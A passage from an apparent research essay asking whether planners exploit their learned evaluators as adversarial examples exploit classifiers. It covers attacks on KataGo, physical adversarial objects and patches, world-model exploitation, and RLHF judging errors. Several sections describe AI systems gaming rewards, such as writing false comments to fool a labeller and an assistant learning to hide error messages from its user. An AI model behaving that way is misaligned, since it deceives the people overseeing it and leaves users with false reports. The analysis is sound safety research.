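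2. When the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the search adds it and the network estimates its value. If the game is over at that point, the search uses the actual result instead.
3. The search updates the averages for every position along the path, then starts another walk.

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored after move $c$, $p(c)$ is the network's probability for that move, $n(c)$ is the number of positions explored after it, $N$ is the total of $n(c)$ over all the moves, and $\alpha$ is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the move that looks worst for the program.

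The second term directs some of the search to moves it has barely examined. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $N$ is 100. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 50% and 50 explored positions, for a total of 0.70. Move B has an average of 0.50, a probability of 5% and one explored position, for a total of 0.75, so the search tries B next. If B's average is still 0.50 then, its total falls to 0.67 and the search returns to A.

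After a set number of these walks, called visits, the program normally plays the move it has explored most. During training, AlphaZero used 800 visits per move and played 21 million games of Go against itself. After each game it adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. In this formula $z$ is the game's actual result, $v$ is the network's estimate of it, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$. The value therefore learns from results, and the move probabilities learn from the search.

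### Strength rises with search

More search makes these programs much stronger. When Wang and colleagues had KataGo networks play one another with different amounts of search, every network's Elo rating rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its visits. They estimate that, without search, the strongest network available at the time plays like a weak professional. Eight visits per move add about 325 Elo points, enough to beat the version without search 87% of the time, and 512 visits add about 1,760. An older, weaker network with 1,600 visits lost 27 of 3,200 games to the newer network playing without search.

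AlphaZero also got stronger in chess and shogi when Silver and colleagues gave it more time per move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that its program kept improving at Go with searches up to 100 times longer than those it had trained with.

Most of the ratings come from games between similar programs, which weakens this evidence because two programs that misjudge the same positions won't exploit each other's mistakes. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) avoids this problem by comparing AlphaZero-style programs with perfect play in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9-by-9 board, a program came within 50 Elo points of perfect play after about three hours of training on one graphics card. However, the training time grew roughly exponentially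 with board size, and nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full-sized Go board.

### Why the search doesn't defeat its own evaluator

AlphaZero's search simulates moves with the exact rules of Go, so it never explores a position that couldn't occur. When it reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result instead of the network's estimate. Errors in the network can still mislead the search, but there is no learned model of the rules to introduce further errors.

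The search also averages values instead of taking the highest. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions, whereas the minimax search in traditional chess programs passes the largest errors up to the move being considered. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of 100 of them will typically be off by 0.01, but the largest will be about 0.25. As with ensembles of reward models, averaging does not reduce an error that all 100 share.

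The opponent's replies provide another check. In the earlier example, with 30 possible actions at each of five steps, the planner could choose any of the 24 or so sequences that led to an overrated situation. In a game, the opponent chooses the second and fourth moves. The program can reach a particular overrated position only if the opponent makes one particular pair of replies out of 900. If the opponent has a better reply and the network values it correctly, the search will shift towards that reply and rate the program's move lower.

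This check also depends on the network's errors being unrelated. Suppose a bad move has three strong replies, and the network has a 1% chance of misjudging each one. It will misjudge all three in one case in a million if the errors are independent, but in one case in a hundred if a single flaw causes all three.

Finally, the network trains on the positions that the search reaches. If the search chooses a move because the network overrates it, the program plays that move, tends to lose, and learns from the result. The commenter on FAR.AI's essay hoped that repeated human ratings would correct reward models in a similar way, but in Go the corrections need no human raters and are always accurate.

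These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't show how much each one matters. Exact rules can't be essential, because Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero learned its own model of how the game works and still improved with long searches in Go. Averaging can't be essential either, since minimax chess programs also improve with more time. But those programs had simpler, hand-designed evaluators, which may have had fewer large errors for minimax to select.

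### What an open-ended planner would lack

A planner acting in the world could average its estimates as AlphaZero does. But it would have no exact rules, so it would have to rely on a world model, which would have its own errors. In most tasks it would also have no opponent whose best replies expose the flaws in its plans. Its designers could make it assume the worst response to every action, but it might then do nothing useful.

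A planner that runs a company could retrain on the outcomes of its plans, but less effectively than a Go program. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without doing harm, and the rules determined the result of every game. The planner can't try the same decision millions of times, and someone has to judge whether the outcome was good. If another learned evaluator makes that judgement, its errors enter the training data.

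MuZero's results on 57 Atari video games offer a small test of this. Most of the games have no opponent that plans ahead, and the program had to learn how each game works. It trained with 50 simulated walks per search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it more walks, its average score rose up to about 100 walks per search and then fell slightly. They presume that its model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. The attacker comparison predicts a decline, but this one was slight even with much longer searches, and MuZero still had exact scores to learn from.

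### An opponent trained to find the errors

The case for treating Go programs as vulnerable comes from what happens when somebody else does the searching. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to beat KataGo using only legal moves. They had gray-box access, which let them run KataGo's network on any position but not use its weights or gradients. (Earlier attacks of this kind had targeted weaker players in simulated robotics.)

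Each adversary started with a small, randomly initialized network and learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved to a stronger version once it was winning often enough.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. It left a few stones in areas that KataGo was about to win, and KataGo passed too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules KataGo got no points for those areas. KataGo's network had estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5%. With 32 or more visits per move, KataGo no longer made this mistake. A plausible reason is that the mistake ends the game almost immediately, so even a short search reaches the true result.

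The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, this time against versions that used more and more search. This produced an attack that was harder for search to detect. The adversary places some stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that such networks have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, because these groups are normally very rare.

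The table shows how the second adversary did against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the ban on early passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is far stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs because all it can do well is exploit this weakness.

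People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

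### Search helps even under attack

The adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, the opposite of what the simple attacker comparison predicts. But the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search, so its predictions of KataGo's replies got worse as KataGo searched more, and this could explain the drop instead.

Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the second adversary. When they gave KataGo more visits, it found a winning move in two of the positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. So search corrects some of the network's worst errors.

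But the attack can adapt to search. The earlier adversary had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits, and the final one against KataGo with up to 131,072. In a sample of the earlier adversary's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. When the final adversary beat KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

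Search probably fails to correct the network's error about cyclic groups because the network makes the same mistake throughout that part of the tree. Averaging thousands of estimates doesn't help if the network treats the ring as safe in nearly all of them, and the opponent's winning reply looks harmless for the same reason. To correct the error, the search has to reach a position close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate it correctly.

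### Two meaningless stones

A different attack looks more like the altered panda. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that shouldn't matter, usually in areas that one player already controlled. They used a stronger search, with 800 visits and the original best move as a hint, to check that the stones changed neither player's chances. The attack succeeded if the program played well in the original position but made a clearly losing move in the altered one.

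With two added stones, the method found such a position in over 90% of games for networks without search. For KataGo with 50 visits, it found one in 58% of a set of self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Amateur players agreed that the move was obviously worse in 90% of the examples they checked. In one case, KataGo saved four of its own stones and missed the chance to kill a much larger group. The network had given the right move such a low probability that 50 visits weren't enough to reveal how good it was.

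Wang and colleagues object that this attack is unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, and according to the altered record, KataGo itself has just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move could make it resign. The objection is fair when it comes to winning games, but the examples still show that a tiny, irrelevant change can disrupt a short search as well as the network it relies on.

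### Repairs that didn't hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. Within months, the original adversary could barely win. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. They ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use. They trained new adversaries against all three defences.

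| Defended program | Its visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the ninth round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

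The adversary in the top row got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack didn't use a ring, but the other adversaries used new versions of it. To a human player, these versions differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defences against one version didn't carry over reliably to the next.

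Still, the defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and training it further didn't help. Defending against a known attack also took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

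Because the transformer had the same weakness, they suspect self-play is the cause. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to build the trap or avoid it. KataGo's network had trained on about 57 million games, and players had used the program since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring. The second adversary learned to exploit it in about a million games. Years of self-play had therefore corrected the errors that KataGo's own search tended to find, but left others that a hostile opponent could reliably steer it into.

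## What physical constraints rule out for a planner

The adversaries that beat KataGo could only make legal moves, and a planner in the physical world can only do what physics allows. Such limits prevent the planner from exploiting some of its evaluator's errors, though not necessarily the harmful ones.

### Two feasible sets

Suppose an evaluator scores camera images of a kitchen, and a robot arm works there. Let $x$ be one photograph of the kitchen, $A$ the plans the arm can carry out, and $g(a)$ the image the camera records after plan $a$. A pixel attacker and the arm can then give the evaluator these inputs:

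$$S_{\text{attacker}} = \{x + \delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\} \qquad S_{\text{planner}} = \{g(a) : a \in A\}$$

If every possible image is a point on a large sheet of paper, the attacker's set is a small disc around $x$, and the planner's set is a thin thread that crosses the disc and winds far across the sheet. Each set lies mostly outside the other, so neither contains the other.

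| | The arm can produce it | The arm can't produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Within $\varepsilon$ of the photograph | The kitchen with the lights very slightly dimmer | The kitchen with a faint, exact pattern over every pixel, like the panda's |
| Further away | The kitchen with all the cups smashed, or with a cloth over the camera | The kitchen with its cups floating in mid-air |

A planner that makes 25 moves with a seven-joint arm chooses 175 numbers. If the final image depends smoothly on those numbers, the images the planner can produce vary in at most 175 dimensions, compared with about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Fawzi and colleagues' result for randomly chosen directions implies that the planner would need a change about 29 times as large as an attacker who edits pixels directly would need to flip the same classifier. This is only a rough guide, because physical changes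 aren't random directions. The arm can also make changes far larger than that.

Better tools widen the range of images a planner can produce. A robot arm with a printer could cover the wall with almost any pattern, and the main constraint would then be how much of the pattern's detail is lost in printing, in the air between the wall and the camera, and in the lens.

### Printed photographs, stop signs and a turtle

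Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone and fed the new photos to the classifier under attack. They pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, in normal indoor light. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stop working after printing and photographing. The table shows results for randomly chosen images, about 100 per row.

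| Attack | Cap on each pixel, out of 255 | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographed printouts | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as for the panda | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| One step, as for the panda | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

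For comparison, the classifier correctly identified 66% to 80% of the photographed printouts of unaltered pictures. The attack that was most effective on digital files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because the multi-step attacks rely on subtler changes, which this process is more likely to destroy.

A car's camera sees a sign from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, used altered pictures of stop signs to attack a detector, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. At half a metre, a multi-step attack cut the detection rate for the printed signs from 65% to 29%. At a metre and a half, the rate fell only from 28% to 27%. The researchers also drove towards altered signs with a camera on the windshield. In one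 run, the detector mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and got all the others right, so a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have stopped.

The experiment has some weaknesses. At the longer distance the detector also missed 72% of the ordinary signs, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. A one-step attack on a separate sign classifier worked better from further away, where it cut accuracy from 30% to 7%. An attack seems to work best at a particular distance, which isn't always a short one. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

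Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built one the same month. Their method, expectation over transformation, includes the viewing conditions in the attack. Let $x$ be the surface colouring of an object, $x'$ the altered colouring, and $y$ the label the attacker wants. Let $t$ be a random way of seeing the object, with its own angle, distance, lighting and printing errors, drawn from a distribution $T$. The attacker solves

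$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \lVert t(x') - t(x) \rVert\big]$$

where $P$ is the classifier's probability and $\lambda$ sets the price of a visible change. At each step, a program renders the object in a batch of random poses, averages the gradients and adjusts the colouring slightly.

Averaging over views can change which pattern an attacker picks. Suppose one pattern raises the score for "rifle" by 5 points from the front but lowers it by 1 point from each side, while a second raises it by 2 points from all three views. An attacker who considers only the front view picks the first pattern. Averaged over the three views, the first pattern raises the score by 1 point and the second by 2, so the new method picks the second.

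Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with such colourings and took 100 photographs of each while moving around them. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave it some other wrong label in 16% and recognized it in 2%. It called the baseball an espresso in 59%, gave it some other wrong label in 31% and recognized it in 10%. It recognized ordinary prints of both objects every time.

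This settled the question about angles more firmly than the question about distance, because the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3 units from the object, while Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. Making an adversarial object work under more conditions also requires changing it more. By Athalye and colleagues' measure, their simulated 3D objects needed changes about 100 times as large as flat pictures did.

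By December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves made physical objects that fooled detectors, though this also took large changes (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Even subtle changes can survive printing if the attacker plans for it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) accounts for the effects of the printer and camera when designing the attack, and in many cases reduces accuracy on the photographs to zero. The same images work poorly when given to the model directly as digital files.

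Whole systems are harder to fool than single networks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial driving systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember where they have seen a sign, so hiding it for a few frames isn't enough.

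Robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, have fared worse. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch 18 cm across, facing the camera, cut a robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a smaller fall on a different robot, from 76% to 36%, but this was still over 80% of the effect in simulation. An attack in *AttackVLA* (2025) succeeded in 42.5% of real-world trials, less often than in simulation. According to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), real robots partly compensate for disturbed decisions because their controllers smooth the movements and their mechanics have some redundancy.

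Physics doesn't protect a network from someone who designs a pattern to fool it. It gives more protection against a planner that isn't looking for such patterns, because an exploit that depends on exact pixel values will rarely survive changes in light and position. The remaining danger comes from errors that don't depend on exact pixel values.

### An opponent that wins by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied attackers that could only move their own bodies. The experiments used simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner's network takes the blocker's joint positions as input, so the blocker can influence that input only by moving.

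An adversary learned to play the blocker against a fixed runner, with less than 3% of the runner's training time and no access to its weights. The adversary never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. It won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To check that the runner was reacting to what it saw, they replaced the adversary's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. Blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar poses alone weren't enough to cause the failure. The adversary must have found particular poses that worked.

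Tighter physical limits weakened the attack. In a sumo game where a player who falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of its three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary players against the other two. It did much worse still when the players had four-legged bodies, which let it control 15 joint positions instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks get easier as the attacker controls more variables, though a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

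Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then won at least as often as the original had, but by tripping the runner, which is closer to ordinary blocking.

These adversaries show that an optimizer can find large errors in a network by controlling only a couple of dozen numbers, all constrained by simulated physics. The inputs it can reach may be a tiny fraction of all possible inputs and still include some where the network fails badly.

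### Plans that fail and plans that work

While a planner is searching, its evaluator usually scores predictions from a world model instead of real camera images, and nothing guarantees that these predictions are physically possible. Let $\hat s$ be the outcome the world model predicts for a plan and $s$ the outcome the plan really has. The amount by which the planner overrates the plan splits into two parts:

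$$U(\hat s) - V(s) = \underbrace{[U(\hat s) - U(s)]}_{\text{world-model error}} + \underbrace{[U(s) - V(s)]}_{\text{evaluator error}}$$

Suppose a cleaning robot predicts that it can slide a vase across the floor without knocking it over, but the vase falls and breaks. The evaluator gives the real result a low score, so the robot detects the error in its world model. If the evaluator instead overrates shiny floors, the robot might coat the kitchen in cooking oil. The plan goes exactly as predicted and the real result scores as high as the robot expected, so the score doesn't reveal the evaluator's error.

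Physics therefore exposes world-model errors but leaves evaluator errors hidden wherever the overrated outcome is one that can really happen. (Finding out may come too late, of course, as with the vase.)

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the classic case of world-model exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller for a scene from the video game Doom, where the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. Training took place entirely inside a world model learned from 10,000 randomly played games. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they formed, which doesn't work in the real game.

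Their remedy was to make the model's predictions more random, by raising a setting called the temperature.

| Temperature | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the real game. The top row of the table probably doesn't show an exploit, though it looks like the most dramatic one. At that row's temperature, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, so the controller can get a near-perfect score without any searching. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence that optimization finds a model's errors.

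Randomness helps here for much the same reason that random viewpoints changed the turtle's colouring. An exploit that depends on one exact prediction no longer has a high average value, and any exploit that survives the averaging is likely to be robust.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured world-model error directly in planners that search for actions leading to a goal image. The cross-entropy method, a common search method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences around those and repeats. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round. On a task where an agent must get through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking while the real distance, measured by the same evaluator,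 grew, so the evaluator detected the failure when given the real result.

This is what the attacker comparison predicts, but it didn't happen in every case. Of 13 combinations of model, task and search method, seven failed, by the end, 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six failed at most 8%. In the wall task's faulty training data, the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, and the search exploited the mismatch. Correcting the positions and retraining raised final success from 39% to 82%.

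The type of search matters too. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found that following the world model's gradient produced plans that looked good in the model but failed in a maze simulator, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap. Tian and colleagues also saw no losses with the cross-entropy method on a maze task, but their other results show that search without gradients isn't safe in general. Some planners adjust the predicted states directly as well as the actions, which gives them freedom closer to a pixel attacker's. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes a planner of this kind that blocks the gradients through the state inputs so that it can't exploit them.

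A planner can often recover from these failures because they show up when it executes the plan. Under the wall task's usual rules, each search stops after 10 rounds and the agent can plan again from wherever it ends up. The success rate under these rules was 88% after the second plan.

Replanning doesn't help when the evaluator wrongly gives the real result a high score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, recounts a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. An evolutionary search arranged real electronic components into circuits, and a formula rewarded steady signals at 25 kHz. One circuit that got a near-perfect score was a radio receiver, not a working oscillator. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified waves from nearby computers. The formula sampled only 2 milliseconds of output, and the signal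 was steady enough over that period to score well.

The search used no world model, so the whole failure was in the score. The score was a hand-written formula, but a learned one could have the same flaw. Real physics made the exploit possible, since a simulation would hardly have included stray radio waves. Physical constraints do rule out other exploits. Dharna and colleagues also describe simulated hide-and-seek players that pushed ramps out through solid walls, which no real robot could do.

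Evaluators for real robots make mistakes even on ordinary footage. *RoboReward* (2026) tested models that judge robots from video and found none that did well across all tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that such models can give the same movement contradictory rewards when someone rewords the instruction. Physical limits on the robot don't prevent these errors, but the errors don't necessarily ruin training. In *RoboReward*, a real robot learned better with the paper's own 8-billion-parameter evaluator than with a leading commercial model, though not as well as with human rewards.

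### Text, code and screens

A language model's text reaches its evaluator directly, without passing through an arm or camera, so each token is both an action and part of the evaluator's input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model could write any of $10^{5000}$ possible 1,000-token texts. Only its learned tendencies and the KL penalty, both of which designers can change, keep it from writing the gibberish that outscored GPT-5.

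When the evaluator scores the finished text itself, the planner also has nothing to predict, so $\hat s = s$ and the world-model error in the formula above is zero. Any overrating is then evaluator error, and executing the plan doesn't reveal it.

Code has to run, but that doesn't constrain its comments, which the computer ignores. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. In one test, the writing model began its programs with comments claiming that they needed advanced skills, when the code was simple and unrelated. The programs had all passed a check that they worked, but the labelling model copied the false claims, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding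 the comments from the labelling model.

This fix removed a whole channel from the planner's feasible set, which is much easier in software than in a kitchen. But software also has bugs, which have no equivalent in the physical world. An agent trained to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse found that clicking on a recipe and quickly closing the window put the item in its inventory without making it, and the reward function counted the item even though it was useless.

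An agent that works on a computer screen comes closest to the pixel attacker. If its evaluator looks at screenshots, the agent can create an image file, open it, and directly set nearly every pixel the evaluator receives, so the attacker's disc lies almost entirely inside the planner's set. Image compression might still disrupt an attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression could each undo a large share of the multi-step attacks, up to 80% or 90%. But an attack can allow for compression, just as the turtle's colouring allowed for changes in the light.

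## Fooling the evaluator's observations and producing bad outcomes it approves

Even when a plan works exactly as predicted, the evaluator can overrate the result, either because it has wrong information about the result or because it gives a bad result a high score despite having accurate information.

### A robot, a camera and a sofa

Suppose a robot cleans a living room, and a learned evaluator scores its work from a camera image. The robot can tidy up properly, or it can push the mess behind the sofa, where the camera can't see it. It can also throw away everything that isn't furniture, including the family's photographs and unpaid bills, and leave the bags by the door.

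Let $s$ be the state of the room and $O(s)$ the camera's image of it. The image doesn't show everything, so several states could have produced it. Let $B(s' \mid O(s))$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to each of them, and let $W(s)$ be the score it would give if it had complete information. Its actual score is

$$U(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, W(s')$$

and the amount by which it overrates the room splits into two parts:

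$$U(s) - V(s) = \underbrace{[U(s) - W(s)]}_{\text{observation error}} + \underbrace{[W(s) - V(s)]}_{\text{value error}}$$

Observation error comes from $O$, when the camera misses something, or from $B$, when the evaluator misreads what the camera shows. Value error comes from $W$. The numbers below are made up to show how each plan could go wrong.

| Plan | Score from the image | Score with complete information | True value |
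|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy up properly | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Push the mess behind the sofa | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Throw everything away | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The altered panda image causes an observation error. The picture still shows a panda, and the classifier is wrong about a fact that anyone can check. The robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that closes its eyes also causes an observation error, as does a robot that covers the lens with a cloth.

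Arguments about planners and flawed values are usually about value error. If a value network overrates a situation, describing it more accurately won't correct the error. Adversarial examples for image classifiers are therefore only indirect evidence for these arguments. They show that networks can be badly wrong about what is in a picture, but concluding that they will be as wrong about what is good requires a further step.

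The split is harder to apply to a network that maps images directly to scores, since it has no separate $B$ and $W$ to inspect. A practical test is to give the evaluator more information about the same outcome. If the score falls towards the true value, the original score contained observation error. Any excess that remains under complete information is value error. By this test the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 is a value error, because the reward model already had the whole text, though intuitively it looks much more like a misreading than a bad preference.

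### The hand that seemed to grasp

The best-known observation error in alignment research involved human judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

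The announcement of this work, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the video. People approved of these clips, so the labels were wrong before the reward model learned from them. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

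Some hand positions happened to look like grasping from that angle, and training reinforced whatever people rated highly. The policy could have learned this behavior without understanding its judges.

Christiano and colleagues also removed the standard penalty on large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from the reward they used to measure success in their robot tasks, because people can't see torques in a clip. That makes sense for testing whether the method learns what people prefer, but the forces would still matter on a real robot.

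The same paper describes what is probably a value error. In one test, the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, with labels generated from the true score. In Pong, a simple table-tennis video game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The ball and both paddles were always on the screen, but the reward model had learned only part of what made play good, and the agent maximized that part.

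### Looking good to someone who can't see everything

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mathematically analyse training with human judges who see only part of what happens. They assume that the judges' values are correct, so $W = V$ and all the error is observation error, and that the judges choose between outcomes according to the value they expect, given their beliefs. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does not account for the difference between what happened and what the judges saw. With unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend only on the state, it therefore favours the policy with the highest average $U$.

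Their main example is an assistant that installs two pieces of software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, for illustration, that the second installation works half the time. A success is worth 5 points. A failure is worth −4 if the user sees the error message and −6 if the assistant hides it, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. On average, showing the messages is then worth 0.5 points and hiding them −0.5.

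After a hidden failure, the log has no record of the second installation. The user thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure, worth −6, or never tried, worth 0, and therefore scores the log at −3. Hiding messages gets an average score of $(5 - 3)/2 = 1$, compared with 0.5 for showing them, so training leads the assistant to hide them. If the user put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds, hiding messages would score lower than showing them.

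To define the two ways a policy can go wrong, Lang and colleagues separate overestimates from underestimates:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, U - V) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, V - U)$$

They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true value.

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has both a higher average score and a higher average $E^+$ than the reference policy. The assistant that hides messages raises the average score from 0.5 to 1 and the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5.
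- A policy shows overjustification if it has both a lower average true value and a lower average $E^-$ than the reference policy. It gives up some true value so that people won't underrate it.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor on last week's work. The student could explain that work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next. The software assistant does something similar if it prints a long log that the user would rather not see, to keep the user from suspecting that it skipped a step.

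Their main theorem concerns the case where the policy that looks best to people and the policy that really is best are different, and neither is best by the other's standard. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Write a bar for a policy's average. Since $U - V = E^+ - E^-$ for every outcome,

$$\bar U - \bar V = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

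Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $\bar U$ and lowers $\bar V$, so the left side goes up. The right side can go up only if overestimates increase or underestimates decrease.

Deceptive inflation fits the comparison with adversarial examples quite well because the policy moves towards outcomes that the judge overrates. Overjustification doesn't fit, because the judge may score the long log accurately. The harm comes from underrating the better option, so a search for overrated outputs would not find it.

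Both problems depend on what the judge believes about the policy. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the exact policy would give correct feedback, even without observing anything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) makes a related point about an AI that interferes with what a person can observe. If the person knows the AI's policy, the interference makes them less certain but doesn't bias their beliefs. But people who train a large neural network don't know its policy in this sense.

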